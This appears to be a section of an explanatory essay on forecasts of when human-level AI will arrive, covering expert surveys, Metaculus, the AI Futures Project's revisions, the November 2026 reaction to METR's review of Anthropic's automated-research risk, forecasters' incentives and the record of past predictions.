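### How wording moves the date

The 2023 poll asked some people when machines would be able to do "every task" and others when they would be able to do every occupation, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

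It makes little sense for the date for occupations to be 69 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do everything a surgeon does could do a surgeon's job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same pool and had several hundred people each, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

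*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. The survey question, however, was only whether machines "could be built" to do the work, even if nobody used them. Some respondents may have considered deployment anyway, and others may have thought of one job that seems hard to automate. The claim that machines will do every task is easier to accept in the abstract than when one thinks of a particular nurse or judge.

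In the answers from December 2024, the date for all occupations was 2098, still 56 years later than the date for all tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. Fourteen months of progress had brought the date for all tasks forward by five years, so the choice of question changed the date about eleven times as much. The polls are poor evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, but better evidence that opinion has moved, because the dates for both questions came forward in both polls.

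Asking experts about past progress can produce even later dates. The economist Robin Hanson asked roughly ten experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and most said less than 10 percent. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take more than 200 years. Hanson's method has the advantage that experts know more about the past than the future, but it fails if progress speeds up. AI Impacts included similar questions in its 2016 survey and, at first glance, did not find such long waits.

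A date can also mean something different when it depends on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting other events.

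A panellist who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach 50 percent only some years later, though news reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI in 2050". But the system itself could arrive earlier than the date suggests, because a majority of the panel might take years to agree that it counted as AGI.

### Forecasters who keep revising

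On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and change them later, the dates are much earlier. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general AI" at August 2028. That requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. About 1,900 forecasters put the "first general AI system" at October 2032. That system also has to pass a harder Turing test and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Both definitions list particular feats, and a machine could manage them without being able to do most people's jobs.

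The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly revises its dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's own median had already slipped to 2028, and others on the team expected later dates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than the scenario and that his date was now "around 2030".

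AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then changed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again. By November, the whole team expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

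| Source | What would have to exist | Year of a 50 percent chance, with the date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *Architects of Intelligence* | Human-level AI, which Ford equated with AGI | 2093 (2018) |
| Müller and Bostrom | A machine as good as a typical human in most professions | 2040 (2012–13) |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
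| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
| LEAP | AI better than a top professional at nearly all desk work | 2050 (2026), if the panel agrees by 2100 that AGI exists |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 (2026) |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 (2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (December 2025), mid-2028 (April 2026) |
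| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |

Differences in definition could explain most of the variation between rows, since a company might automate its research decades before robots could do every physical job. Each forecast that was repeated has moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise finds that expert forecasts have shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term.

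A good forecaster's changes should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to have an earlier date next year ought to adopt it now. The steady movement towards earlier dates in the AI Impacts polls is therefore a sign that researchers may have been adjusting too slowly. But three changes in the same direction are weak grounds for subtracting a few more years from the latest dates, and Kokotajlo's move to later dates in 2025 shows that the direction can reverse.

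The midpoint also doesn't show how uncertain the forecasters say they are. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's model gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after 2195.

### What Ford's interviewees said later

Sixteen of Ford's 18 guesses are anonymous, so nobody can compare them with what the same people say now. But several of Ford's interviewees have since described changing their minds.

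Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. The same month he predicted on social media that it would take 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". In July, Bengio told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within two decades, possibly within a few years.

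Hassabis has changed his forecast less. In 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and he has often said that he and his co-founders planned DeepMind in 2010 as a project of about 20 years. Kurzweil kept to 2029 in his 2024 book. Brooks has also kept to his view. In his 2018 list of predictions, he gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

The changes by Hinton and Bengio deserve attention because both men had spent their careers on neural networks, which made it uncomfortable to admit that the work might soon be dangerous. But they were reacting to the same few language models at about the same time, so their changes are not independent. Neither published a calculation from which others could derive a range of 5 to 20 years.

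LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he does not expect it to take as long as many people therefore assume. In October 2024 he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade". He disagreed with Sam Altman of OpenAI far more about how to get there than about when, and he added that his estimate did not differ much from the "several thousand days" in which Altman thought superintelligence might arrive.

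In a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in 2025, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents were asked whether current approaches are enough and were not asked for a date, although critics of the AI companies often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off.

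Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the researchers, 52.4 percent thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3 percent said that it already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years.

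Those last three groups contain 68 of the 103 respondents, and 54 respondents thought a breakthrough was necessary, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. They expected the breakthrough soon, unless some of them thought it had already happened. The poll is too small, and its selection of researchers too unclear, to represent the field, but it does show that people can think current methods are not enough without thinking AGI is decades away.

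### The revisions of November 2026

Experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, according to the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which the news site Defense One published on 19 November 2026. Rodriguez attributes almost the same admission of error to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Greenblatt changed his mind after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, and he said METR's report had shifted his view substantially towards superintelligence arriving within one to two years.

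Greenblatt misjudged the recent pace of research at one company. Admitting that mistake does not make his new forecast for the date of superintelligence right. Others who revised their views were also less certain than the headline suggests. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

The AI Futures Project made the largest revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030. The group calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November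 below 4 percent.

Lifland and colleagues then extended the new figures in several ways. A simple projection of how good AI is at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate. It is hard to put much trust in that date because it relies on the rare outcomes of a model that had just failed. The team says it published quickly, might have made modelling errors, and has not worked out why the old model was wrong.

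All of these revisions depend heavily on a single report. If ten forecasters bring their dates forward after reading it, they are all responding to the same evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the test scores in METR's report overstate how much progress has sped up. Claude Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which normally gives a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 percent of this smaller acceleration, it would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of the range Greenblatt originally expected.

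Shlegeris replies that the scores were only the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic did not redact, not METR's main reason. That may be true, but outsiders cannot judge the redacted parts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a less alarming conclusion than many of the reactions did. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

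Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that OpenAI released richer data the same month, which showed only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. If AI were about to transform research everywhere, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect, unless Anthropic's models or methods were much better suited to the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with shorter dates but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below, and asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

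For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and then go from assisting AI developers to developing AI itself, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. More evidence that AI companies' models help with research would therefore confirm what most of the researchers already expected, but it wouldn't show which of their later predictions is right.

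### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Polls can miss the people who know most. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 received 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations, about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 people in its analysis. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because the survey took its names from publication venues where those companies publish less and less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems for internal use, so outside researchers may increasingly base their forecasts on old models.

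People who work closely with the technology do not necessarily judge dates well. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to be too optimistic: those who think a project will succeed are more likely to join it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Müller and Bostrom's results fit this, since the AGI conference group gave the earliest median date. But in a 2017 poll listed by AI Impacts, experts gave later dates than the public. The median was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts, compared with 2039 among non-experts. Apparently, knowing how hard the work is can also lead experts to predict later dates.

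Money also makes expert dates harder to trust, because a company can raise more if investors think AGI is near. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned sale of shares that it had crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one year. Investors may welcome such a claim, although a company can face legal penalties for misleading them. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company builds the world models that he says language models lack, and a well-known critic of AI would lose some standing if proved wrong.

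Mother Jones describes the people most worried about extinction as a small world with many personal connections. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see anything. One co-author of its report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR says its updated policy would require a person in that position to withdraw.

An expert's financial interests or social ties don't show that their date is wrong, and a disinterested professor can still be badly informed. It is sensible to give more weight to estimates whose reasoning others can examine, and to be wary of a consensus among people who share an employer or a social circle.

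### Past forecasts in both directions

Many AI predictions have given dates that proved too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects them. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

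A collection of failed predictions can't show how often forecasters fail. It also overrepresents dates that were too early, because a prediction of human-level AI within 20 years can be proved wrong in 20 years, while a prediction that it will take at least a century can be proved wrong only if it arrives sooner. The famous forecasters were also not typical of their time. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and AI Impacts calculates that fewer than a third expected human-level AI by 1992. Almost another third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. The median estimate was 50 years away, which is longer than in any AI Impacts poll that asked when AI would be able to do all tasks.

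Recent forecasters have often erred in the other direction, as Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project did about the speed of research in 2026, but their record is more mixed than this suggests. A participant in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts cited an earlier estimate that AI's contribution to research speed was only 17 percent of what *AI 2027* had predicted by that point. After METR's report, the same group calculated that the contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's usefulness in research changed very quickly or nobody can yet measure it well. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work makes the second explanation more likely.

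Experts' short-range predictions can be checked sooner. The researchers polled in 2023 thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that processes payments, or fine-tune a language model, without help. Current coding agents can probably do both, so those estimates look somewhat late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, which should show who forecasts such things well. It is less clear whether the best of them would also be good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can learn from dozens of questions about next year's models, but they can check a date for human-level AI only once, perhaps decades after predicting it.
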